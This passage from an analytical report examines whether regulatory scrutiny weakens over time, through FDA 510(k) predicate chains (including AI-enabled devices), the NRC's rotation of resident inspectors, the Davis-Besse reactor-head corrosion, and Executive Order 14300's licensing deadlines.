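He did not accept a general increase in Coast Guard attendance at the societies' audits. The agency would instead choose which audits to attend based on risk, using better data. This approach is sensible if the data are good, but it had recently worked poorly. El Faro reached the high-risk list partly because a software error counted a fatal heart attack as a sign of danger, although the ship's age and type had already brought it to the threshold.

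Congress made some of the changes compulsory in October 2018 with the Hamm Alert Maritime Safety Act. The Act requires the Coast Guard to keep an office, staffed with inspectors, investigators and auditors, to oversee the societies. The Coast Guard must also publish information each year on how well American ships comply, including detention rates by type of ship. It must identify any society that missed a major fault for which the Coast Guard later took action against the ship.

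Detention rates are a poor measure of whether scrutiny has recovered, because they depend on how hard inspectors look as well as on the ships' condition. The number of faults that classification societies missed is more informative, provided the Coast Guard also reports how many ships its own experts re-examined and how those ships were chosen.

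## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Aircraft and ships have to meet written standards, whoever checks them. Most of the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before sale only have to match a device already on the market, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison, so a new device can differ greatly from any that was tested. Because the FDA's own staff decide nearly all these cases, the cases can be used to check whether approvals can drift without delegation.

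### What a clearance means

The FDA generally did not review devices before sale until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which created three classes. Class I covers low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, and class III covers devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk. Congress meant class III devices to go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must use clinical data to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For other devices, a manufacturer had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling one and show that it was "substantially equivalent" to a device on the market before the law.

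Congress defined "substantial equivalence" in 1990. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and raises no different questions of safety. The FDA may ask for clinical data when the technology differs.

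The 1976 law had tied the comparison to devices that predated it. The 1990 law also let manufacturers cite devices that the FDA had cleared since 1976, so the point of comparison could move forward with every clearance.

A clearance is therefore weaker evidence of safety and effectiveness than it may seem. The FDA and the Supreme Court both take it to mean that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, but the FDA never examined the original predicates individually. Its advisory panels judged the risks of each type of device when assigning it to a class. When the Institute of Medicine reported, about a third of devices entering the American market came through 510(k), 67 percent were exempt from review, and about 1 percent had premarket approval.

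### The ancestry of a hip implant

Suppose the FDA accepts an artificial hip with a ball 10 percent wider than that of its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. If the FDA then accepts hips from four more manufacturers, each using the previous hip as its predicate and making the ball another 10 percent wider, the fifth ball is 61 percent wider than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Each reviewer made the comparison the law required, and none had to compare the fifth device with the original. Amended aircraft certificates carry old approvals forward in a similar way.

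In July 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball that moves in a metal cup. Innolitics' *K080991*, a copy of the FDA's record, lists an earlier DePuy cup as the implant's predicate. According to Innolitics' *K040627*, the FDA had cleared that cup in August 2005 by comparison with three devices: another DePuy cup, a metal hip from Wright Medical, and a set of DePuy heads and sleeves.

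In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg used the FDA's database and documents from its Freedom of Information Office to trace these links from the ASR XL back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 heads and sleeves. The links ended at three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

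The new implant also combined three features that no manufacturer had put together before. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a news report by a professional society for regulatory staff, lists them as the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its larger head. Each resembled a feature of an earlier device. The researchers called this a "split predicate". It is a harder problem than gradual enlargement, because a reviewer who checked every part against the earlier version might still miss how the parts would behave together.

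DePuy had not run a clinical study. In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the device needed revision surgery at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year revision rate at about 13 percent, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a trial might have caught the problem, since it appeared in the Australian data within nine months.

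We cannot tell from one failed implant how often such chains lead to a failed device. The researchers picked the ASR XL because it had failed, and a successful hip might have an equally long chain of predecessors. Congress also had not intended the ASR XL to go through 510(k). Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, and the law let manufacturers use 510(k) for older class III types only until the FDA either moved the type to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990, Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work. In December 2012, 19 class III types could still use 510(k). The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

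### Surgical mesh

Surgeons implant mesh, a sheet of synthetic fibre or tissue, to support weakened parts of the body. They first used it for hernias and later placed it through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder press against the vaginal wall. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced these products forwards from Ethicon's Mersilene Mesh, in use for hernias since 1954, and Boston Scientific's ProteGen Sling, which the FDA cleared in 1996. They searched for submissions that cited either device's clearance number, then for submissions that cited those.

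They found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of the 61 descendants. For the 29 products whose dates they could compare, the first published randomised trial always came after clearance, by a median of 5 years and in one case by 14. The chain had also crossed from one part of the body to another. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* explains that ProteGen relied on Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen over safety concerns in 1999, according to Drugwatch's *Vaginal Mesh Devices Released Without Clinical Trials* (2017), but its descendants remained on sale.

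The FDA tried to fill the gap in 2012 by ordering manufacturers to study mesh already on the market. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of these orders. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it changed the stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. Heneghan had been an expert witness in a device lawsuit, but the counts come from public records.

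Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, looked for the ancestors of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The 74 with usable records typically cited one predicate each, which had entered the market only about four and a half years earlier. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

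The researchers also traced new meshes back to recalled ones. Three meshes in the network were recalled for flaws in design or material, but each had been on sale for three to five years by then, long enough for manufacturers to cite it in later applications. Twelve of the 74 new meshes (16 percent) descended from at least one of the three. These 12 did not necessarily inherit a flaw, since a later manufacturer may have changed that part of the design, and public records rarely show whether this happened. None of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each had clinical data on the FDA's website.

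Predicate creep is the gradual change of a technology through repeated clearances, each based on a slightly different predicate. A long chain of clearances doesn't necessarily involve much change, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, used the FDA's product codes to detect it. These codes group devices by use and technology. The ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, contained 50 devices, including cryosurgery units, an operating table and a balloon syringe. These devices had 15 different codes. A change of code marks a step worth examining, but it doesn't show that the step was unsafe or that the FDA's reviewers missed the change.

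### Whether to replace the test

In July 2011 the Institute of Medicine committee concluded that 510(k) could not screen devices for safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA not to spend more on trying to fix 510(k), and instead to gather the information needed to design a replacement, which Congress would then enact. The committee did not believe there was a public health crisis, and it thought years of clinical use gave some confidence in older devices. But data on devices after sale were too poor to support firm conclusions either way.

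The FDA replied on the day of publication that it did not think 510(k) should be abolished, but that it was open to other improvements. RAPS reported that in February 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, told Bloomberg News that the law required the centre to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered the device off the market. Most manufacturers recall devices voluntarily, so a device withdrawn for safety reasons could still support a new clearance.

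The strongest defence of the route is that cleared devices seldom fail in the most serious way. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* compared devices that received 510(k) clearance between 2008 and 2017 with those that received premarket approval. Within nine years, manufacturers had recalled 12.6 percent of the 510(k) devices and 32.0 percent of those with premarket approval. For class I recalls, the most serious kind, the figures were 0.9 and 5.8 percent. Premarket approval is for riskier products, so these figures cannot show that the lighter review is as good, but they do show that most clearances do not lead to a known disaster.

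### When the predicate has been recalled

Two studies published in January 2023 tested whether problems with a predicate predict problems with its successors. In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) used software to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. They then matched the devices with class I recalls and the less serious class II recalls up to the end of 2020. Manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4 percent.

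Of the devices, 93.9 percent cited predicates with no ongoing recalls, 4.3 percent cited predicates with one, 1.0 percent with two, and 0.8 percent (about 280 devices) with three or more. Devices in the last group were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls (95 percent confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77), an increase equal to about 81 percent of the average recall rate. The interval is wide because the group is small.

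Devices that cited more predicates were also more likely to be recalled, though this association was much weaker, at 1.25 percentage points per standard deviation. This fits the worry about split predicates, but complicated devices also tend to need more predicates and have more parts that can fail. Devices whose newest predicate was older were slightly less likely to be recalled, by 0.78 percentage points per standard deviation. This weakens the case for FDA leaders' 2018 proposal to steer manufacturers away from predicates more than ten years old, though an old predicate may simply be a sign of a settled technology.

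The companion study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), looked only at class I recalls. Its sample was 156 devices cleared through 510(k) and subject to class I recalls from 2017 to 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*. Of these, 44.1 percent had predicates that had also had a class I recall. Devices with such a predicate were about six times as likely as similar devices to have a class I recall, according to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. The narrower definition leaves out some serious failures, such as the ASR XL hip, whose recall the FDA put in class II, as its record *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) shows.

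In response, the FDA argued that fewer than 150 such recalls in five years should be weighed against the more than 120,000 devices that had used the route. But the 120,000 must cover several decades, since the agency reviewed about 13,200 submissions for class I and II devices from 2003 to 2007. A fairer denominator would be the devices still in use, which nobody has counted. The FDA is right that the absolute risk is low. The findings are more useful for choosing which submissions to check more closely, since the predicate's recall is often public before the FDA decides.

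Neither study can establish why devices cleared by comparison with recalled devices are more likely to be recalled themselves. A new device may inherit the earlier one's flaw, but some kinds of device fail more often regardless of which earlier device they were compared with, and some manufacturers are quicker to issue recalls.

### Accredited outside reviewers

The FDA has delegated some device reviews under a 1997 law that lets a manufacturer pay an accredited outside body to review its 510(k) submission. The body sends the FDA a recommendation, and the agency then has 30 days to decide. Congress excluded class III devices and permanent implants from the original scheme, so outside reviewers could not have handled the ASR XL or pelvic mesh.

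Few manufacturers have used the scheme, partly because FDA staff often repeated the outside body's review, which removed much of the benefit of paying for it. In a 2017 user-fee agreement with industry, the FDA agreed to plan for an end to routine repeat reviews. The agency had kept checking the outside bodies' work for about twenty years, until industry objected. An acclimatized regulator would have let the repeat reviews lapse without outside pressure, although FDA staff may have kept doing them because they were reluctant to give up work rather than because they were vigilant.

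### AI-enabled devices

Most devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, take the same route. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software for analysing heart scans, cites a count of 1,016 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Of these, 97.1 percent came through 510(k) and 3.2 percent had support from high-quality clinical trials.

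Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third started from a predicate that did not use AI. The AI's task also changed often along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology. Software that learns from examples can fail on patients unlike those in its training data, a failure its conventional predicate may not have had. The reviewer decides whether that counts as a "different question of safety".

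The proportion of predicates that use AI may be growing. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 155 AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Their manufacturers cited 141 different main predicates, 91 of which used AI. The FDA had also cleared 137 of the 141 through 510(k). Comparing one AI device with another removes one source of mismatch, but the first AI device in the chain may still have been cleared by comparison with a conventional one.

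Few AI-enabled devices have been recalled so far, but the recalls have come early. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. That 4.8 percent is lower than the 11.4 percent for 510(k) devices in general, but many of the AI devices have been on sale for less time. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that most of the recalls involved products without clinical validation, and suggested making clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

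AI software also changes after clearance because developers retrain it. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and draft guidance on what submissions for AI devices should contain in January 2025.

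A change plan hands testing to the manufacturer, much as an aircraft maker's unit members take over findings from the FAA. It also corrects a weakness of the predicate chain, because the FDA sees the range of permitted changes at the start, whereas it never sees the total in a series of separate clearances. As a further safeguard, the 2022 law lets other devices use as a predicate only the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer changed later under its plan. How much this protects depends on how tightly reviewers limit each plan.

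In February 2025 the government dismissed probationary FDA staff, including device reviewers, and recalled some of them within days. In March the Department of Health and Human Services announced a cut of about 3,500 FDA posts, which it said would spare reviewers of drugs and devices. If reviewers later asked fewer questions about each AI device, the loss of staff could be the reason. Testing for acclimatization would therefore require comparing reviewers whose workload had not changed.

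### Relaxed reviewers or a moving standard

Most of the drift comes from the legal test. A reviewer who compares a hip implant with its predicate as strictly as the first reviewers did in 1976 can still clear a device very different from the original, because the law makes the reference point move. In 1997 Congress also limited the issues reviewers could consider and required the FDA to request only the "least burdensome" evidence when a device used new technology.

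The record of decisions is consistent with this. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had judged devices equivalent at a high rate throughout the 35 years, whereas refusals should have become rarer as clearances accumulated if reviewers had grown more lenient. From 2005 to 2007, about 15 percent of the class II and III submissions that received a decision involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5 percent of those equivalent. These rates are weak evidence about reviewers' effort, because a reviewer may ask many questions before clearing a device, and manufacturers withdraw some applications that would have failed.

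Reviewers did have some discretion, and the FDA used it unevenly. Under the 1990 law, it could have asked for clinical data on the ASR XL, whose larger head was a change in design. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite research showing that reviewers applied terms such as "intended use" inconsistently because the agency had never defined them clearly. The Institute of Medicine found that a lack of staff and money kept the FDA from finishing its guidance. The user fees that Congress introduced in 2002 also came with target times for decisions, a pressure studied more closely in drug review. These failings in how the agency used its powers do not show a decline from an earlier, stricter practice.

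Pelvic mesh comes closest to testing the two explanations, because the FDA cleared dozens of mesh devices for transvaginal prolapse repair by comparison and later judged the same products by a different standard. In January 2016 it moved them into class III, which meant that manufacturers had to show safety and effectiveness directly. In April 2019 it ordered the two companies still selling such mesh to stop, because their evidence fell short. The FDA also knew much more about the harm by then, so the change of standard does not fully explain the decision. But an agency whose staff had simply grown used to mesh would probably have found a reason to let the last two products stay.

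## Nuclear power: Davis-Besse, inspector rotation and the licensing deadlines of 2025 and 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants. It stations inspectors at each plant and limits how long they may stay, so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. The limit has risen from three years to ten, mostly because the agency had trouble paying for moves and filling the posts. The limit did not prevent the failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors saw signs of a leak for about three years while acid ate through the lid of the reactor. Since May 2025 the agency has also had to carry out a presidential order to license reactors faster.

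### Resident inspectors and the limit on their stay

NRC inspectors used to travel to plants from regional offices. After a trial, the commissioners decided in June 1977 to post inspectors full time at every operating plant, and the first 20 started in fiscal year 1978. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's senior staff official, is the source for this history. The agency wanted to know more about conditions at the plants, check owners' performance for itself and respond faster to incidents. A plant typically has a senior resident inspector and at least one junior colleague.

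Congress worried early on that inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with plant staff. In 1980 the NRC replied that it was choosing experienced inspectors, strengthening their code of conduct, keeping them in frequent contact with regional supervisors and limiting each posting to three years. It also wanted two inspectors at every plant but could not yet afford them.

| Year | Longest stay at one site | Main reason for the change |
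|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Concern that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and a supply of experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

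The commissioners attributed their 1998 decision to "the realities of the budget situation", according to *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998), the memorandum recording it. A year earlier, Callan had written that experience showed the five-year limit helped maintain objectivity, but he offered no measurement of the effect.

There is a good argument for longer stays. GAO found in 1983 that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant. A three-year limit therefore leaves one or two years of fully proficient work, while a ten-year limit leaves eight or nine. The limit also mattered less than it seems for junior inspectors, because many left early. For much of the workforce, the NRC's problem was too little familiarity with the plant. If every inspector had stayed exactly five years and start dates had been evenly spread, their average time in post at any moment would have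 been 2.5 years. In November 1997 the average was 2.13 years for senior residents and 1.36 for junior ones. The share of inspectors leaving the programme each year had doubled since 1994, from 11 to 22 percent.

In 2024 the NRC changed one of its manuals to let an inspector serve several tours at the same plant, including consecutive ones, if senior managers agreed, but it left the seven-year limit in another manual unchanged. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) examined a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then become resident inspector at the same owner's neighbouring plant. It found no breach of policy but criticised the inconsistent guidance.

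The commissioners approved the ten-year limit on 16 September 2025. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) explained that requiring inspectors to relocate at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) directs the staff to assess later how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not how it affects objectivity. When the NRC (2026) extended the ten-year limit to inspectors at nuclear fuel plants in June 2026, it also issued guidance on objectivity, under which these inspectors must spend at least a week a year inspecting elsewhere.

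### The cavity at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a pressurized-water reactor whose cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter the reactor vessel through metal nozzles in its lid, called the head. If a nozzle cracks, escaping water flashes to steam and leaves behind boric acid, which can corrode carbon steel quickly when wet.

Engineers had known about nozzle cracks since a French plant found them in 1991. In 1993 the NRC accepted the industry's view that routine inspections would reveal any leak long before the acid did serious damage. In spring 2001 the Oconee plant found cracks running around several nozzles, a type that could eventually break a nozzle off. On 3 August the NRC issued a bulletin recommending that the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

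The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the head of the NRC's reactor office accepted a compromise that let Davis-Besse run until 16 February 2002 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions and then examined every nozzle.

On 5 March, a cracked nozzle tipped sideways after workers had repaired it. Acid had dissolved the steel beside it, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the 6.63-inch-thick head. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the reactor's cooling water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

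### What the inspectors had seen

An internal NRC team investigated the agency's part in the failure. It concluded in the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* that the damage was preventable and that NRC staff had known about the symptoms for years.

Filters in the monitors that sample air around the reactor began clogging with boric acid in late 1998. The plant had been replacing them monthly, but by May 1999 it was changing one every day. That month a reddish-brown material began to collect on them, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide (rust), probably from a very small steam leak. Workers also cleaned acid off the air coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and 11 more times before the shutdown in 2002. The resident inspectors and their regional supervisor knew about the leak. The supervisor asked FirstEnergy about it on his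 visits and received plausible explanations, such as leaking flanges above the head, although the company's own inspection in 1999 had found no flange leaks.

The best chance to catch the damage came in spring 2000, when the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the reactor head. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He later recalled white crystals and nothing that suggested a large quantity. One of FirstEnergy's reports described about 15 gallons of red-brown leakage, but he was not sure which report he had read. He also trusted the company to deal with the acid because he had reviewed its corrosion programme favourably the year before.

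His confidence was unearned, and it is the clearest example in this case of an earlier approval making an official less demanding. He had reviewed the programme because acid had corroded nuts on one of the plant's valves, for which the NRC cited FirstEnergy in August 1999. The agency never checked whether the promised improvements had worked.

Other inspectors missed the acid for more ordinary reasons. Before a 2001 inspection of how FirstEnergy handled reported problems, an NRC team chose cases from a list of one-line summaries. The summary for the 15-gallon report mentioned acid but not its colour or quantity, and the team did not select it. A plant files thousands of such reports a year, too many for the team to read in full.

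Some of this resembles habituation. The resident inspectors discussed the leak in five consecutive reports between February and September 1999. No later inspection report records a check on FirstEnergy's search for the source, although the filters kept clogging and nobody had explained the rust. But by then the measured leak had fallen from a peak of 0.8 gallons a minute to between 0.1 and 0.3, after FirstEnergy reversed a change to some valve piping. The limit was 1 gallon a minute. An attentive inspector might also have thought that the problem was easing. The NRC team considered the rust critical evidence that should have corrected that impression.

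### Vacancies and a good reputation

From November 1998 to October 1999, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC had moved the senior inspector to another plant and eventually promoted the junior inspector to replace him. In the regional office, the engineer's post that supported Davis-Besse was empty for most of a year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. For part of that time, the regional supervisor was also responsible for Clinton, a plant the NRC was watching closely during a long shutdown.

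In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours at Davis-Besse, about 44 percent fewer than the average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. The agency gave priority to plants with known problems and regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, partly because of gaps in the NRC's own records. Its running list of issues at the plant contained only two entries from the five reports on the leak, and both praised FirstEnergy's response. Officials who used the list to judge performance could not tell from it that the source of the rust was still unknown.

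Vacancies explain the thin coverage in 1999 better than they explain the missed opportunity in 2000, when the plant again had two resident inspectors. By then the staff were adapting to a new inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which started that April. Lack of training also mattered, since none of the inspectors the team interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion. Rotation might have helped, because an inspector from another plant would not have had to question his own favourable review, but an untrained newcomer might have accepted the same explanations.

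### The owner's costs

The NRC's inspector general reported on the extension in December 2002. His five findings appear in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the NRC chairman's rebuttal, written for the commissioners. The inspector general concluded that the extension was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also thought the agency had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant.

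Meserve replied that the staff had allowed the extension only after unanimously agreeing that it raised no significant safety concern, and that the bulletin had always let owners justify a later date. The cracks FirstEnergy found were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity, so he considered it unfair to judge the decision by it. But he accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. They published the details only in December 2002, a year after the decision.

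Both accounts could be right. If the staff sincerely thought the plant was safe until February, it was reasonable to weigh the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve is persuasive about the cracks, but inspections are also meant to find faults that nobody has predicted, and a case for an extension that considers only the expected faults gives no assurance about the others.

The extension lasted 47 days, but the damage had probably begun around 1996, so the years of unexplained symptoms are better evidence of weak oversight than the disputed extension. FirstEnergy's conduct also complicates the case, as Boeing's did with MCAS. The company's 2001 statements to the NRC about its past inspections of the head did not match its own records and videotapes. The NRC team thought that accurate information might have led the agency to the damage a few months earlier. The NRC (2004) told GAO in a letter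 that the Justice Department was investigating the company's disclosures.

The NRC tightened its oversight afterwards. Its review team made 51 recommendations, including training on corrosion, minimum staffing for resident inspectors and long-term follow-up of problems that had not become formal violations. According to the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers endorsed all but two.

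### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025. It requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations and replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. The agency must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor of any type. According to the State of Oklahoma's summary, *Executive Order 14300*, it must also decide within one year whether an existing reactor may keep running.

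Fee caps enforce the deadlines. The NRC has to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it bills applicants by the hour. Once a review reaches the cap, the agency cannot charge for further work, so extra questions cost it money.

The order also creates a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. Relying on another agency's tests avoids duplicate work, as the Coast Guard's programme for cargo ships did. But a test reveals only the problems that occur during it, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse took years to develop in a reactor that had been running normally.

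Beyond procedural changes, the order requires the NRC to reconsider the assumption behind its radiation limits, that any dose carries some risk in proportion to its size. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the new rules as balancing safety against the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security. According to the State of Oklahoma summary, the order also tells the NRC to cut staff, although the agency was already short of resident inspectors. In its 2025 self-assessment, the NRC reported that seven resident offices had been less than 90 percent staffed, an improvement on earlier years.

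### The arguments over speed

The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) contrasted the present with 1954 to 1978, when the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. The president wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked for still more in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), including an office dedicated to licensing new reactors, the abolition of the NRC's regional offices, and the streamlining of its research, investigations and inspector general's offices. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) was more moderate, arguing that the NRC had recently shortened its reviews and could go further under existing law while preserving safety and the quality of its analysis.

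The main objection to the deadlines is that nobody can know at the start how many questions an unfamiliar design will raise. The NRC has to reach a decision by the deadline, not grant an approval, so it could refuse an application that it had not had time to examine. But that would be hard when the president has told the agency to help quadruple nuclear capacity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) lists this tension first among the year's problems, under a heading that pairs reform with "Ensuring Regulatory Integrity".

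The order gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish the new rules. Even a deadline rule completed that day would not require a decision on a new application before May 2028, so the effect of the deadlines on review quality will take time to appear. The commissioners had meanwhile approved several changes to inspections and environmental reviews.

| Date | What the commissioners approved |
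|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | Ten-year stays for resident inspectors |
| 26 January 2026 | A first set of changes to the Reactor Oversight Process |
| 25 March 2026 | A rule exempting more kinds of decision from environmental review |
| By 30 March 2026 | A cut of about 38 percent in safety inspection |
| 3 April 2026 | A cut of about 50 percent in security inspection |
| 13 April 2026 | A general environmental impact statement for new reactors |

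Not all of these resulted from the order. The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2025 Commission Papers* shows that the two environmental rules belong to proceedings the agency numbered in 2018 and 2020. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had also required a review of inspections, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Proposes Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement* (2025) explains.

The cuts in inspection are the largest since the Reactor Oversight Process began, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Plants will keep at least two resident inspectors, whose presence is expected to reduce visits by regional teams, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC has run mock attacks to test plants' guards, but in a step towards delegation, the owners will run them by 2028 while the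 NRC watches, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

### Relaxation from above and from within

The president ordered the licensing deadlines, much as Congress instructed the FAA in 2018 to make full use of delegation. Shortening reviews to comply with such an order is not acclimatization. The NRC itself chose to let inspectors stay longer, but money and recruitment explain that choice well enough.

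The 38 percent cut in safety inspection is harder to classify. Congress had asked for a review and the president for a complete revision, but the NRC staff proposed the cut and justified it by "25+ years of experience and lessons learned". An acclimatized agency would give that reason, but so would an agency whose record justified lighter checks. Required hours for reactor safety had already fallen since the first year of the Reactor Oversight Process, while security hours had risen, according to an earlier staff proposal reported by the trade magazine POWER. At that stage the staff did not adopt an industry request to close some findings sooner. The decline therefore seems to have begun inside the agency and sped up under outside pressure.

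Twenty-five years of experience would justify the cut if it showed that inspectors rarely found anything important in the hours being dropped. Davis-Besse gives reason to doubt that. It received 44 percent fewer inspection hours than average in 1999, the year rust appeared on its filters, and still kept its good reputation. The two percentages measure somewhat different things, and one plant proves little. The NRC could get better evidence by first cutting hours at only some plants and sending specialists to re-inspect them.

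The commissioners also changed the kind of inspection in which inspectors passed over the 15-gallon report in 2001. In 2000 the NRC required a team to examine each plant's handling of reported problems every year. A team will now do this every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope. Inspectors will also record fewer findings of very low safety significance under the revised process. This could help them concentrate on serious faults, and the staff expect clearer and more consistent reports. But the leak at Davis-Besse had not produced even a minor finding under the Reactor Oversight Process before FirstEnergy discovered the cavity, so a higher threshold would make a similar case harder to spot. It would also make a decline in inspectors' attention harder to detect, because a fall in recorded findings could reflect the new threshold.

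## Field studies of inspectors and reviewers: familiarity, workload and turnover

In the cases so far, familiarity with a firm, heavy workloads and staff turnover usually occurred together, so we can't tell from any single accident or approval which of them lowered scrutiny. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by comparing thousands of inspections and reviews. There is fairly good evidence that people check less carefully when they have less time. Weaker evidence suggests that familiarity also makes them less careful, and there is hardly any evidence on turnover. Most of these findings concern individual inspectors, whereas regulatory acclimatization is a claim about a whole agency.

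Many of these researchers count the violations that inspectors record, which depend on the state of the site as well as on the inspector. If an inspector records fewer violations on a third visit, the inspector may have relaxed or the firm may have fixed its faults. Firms also prepare for inspections. Chen and Dillender found that nursing homes across the United States used more and better staff and improved care in response to an inspection, then dropped nearly all of these changes as soon as it was over. The ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, but they probably didn't measure how good any home was on an ordinary day. To avoid these problems, researchers need a measure of quality that inspectors don't control, or a comparison of different inspectors at the same site.

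### Inspectors who return to the same plant

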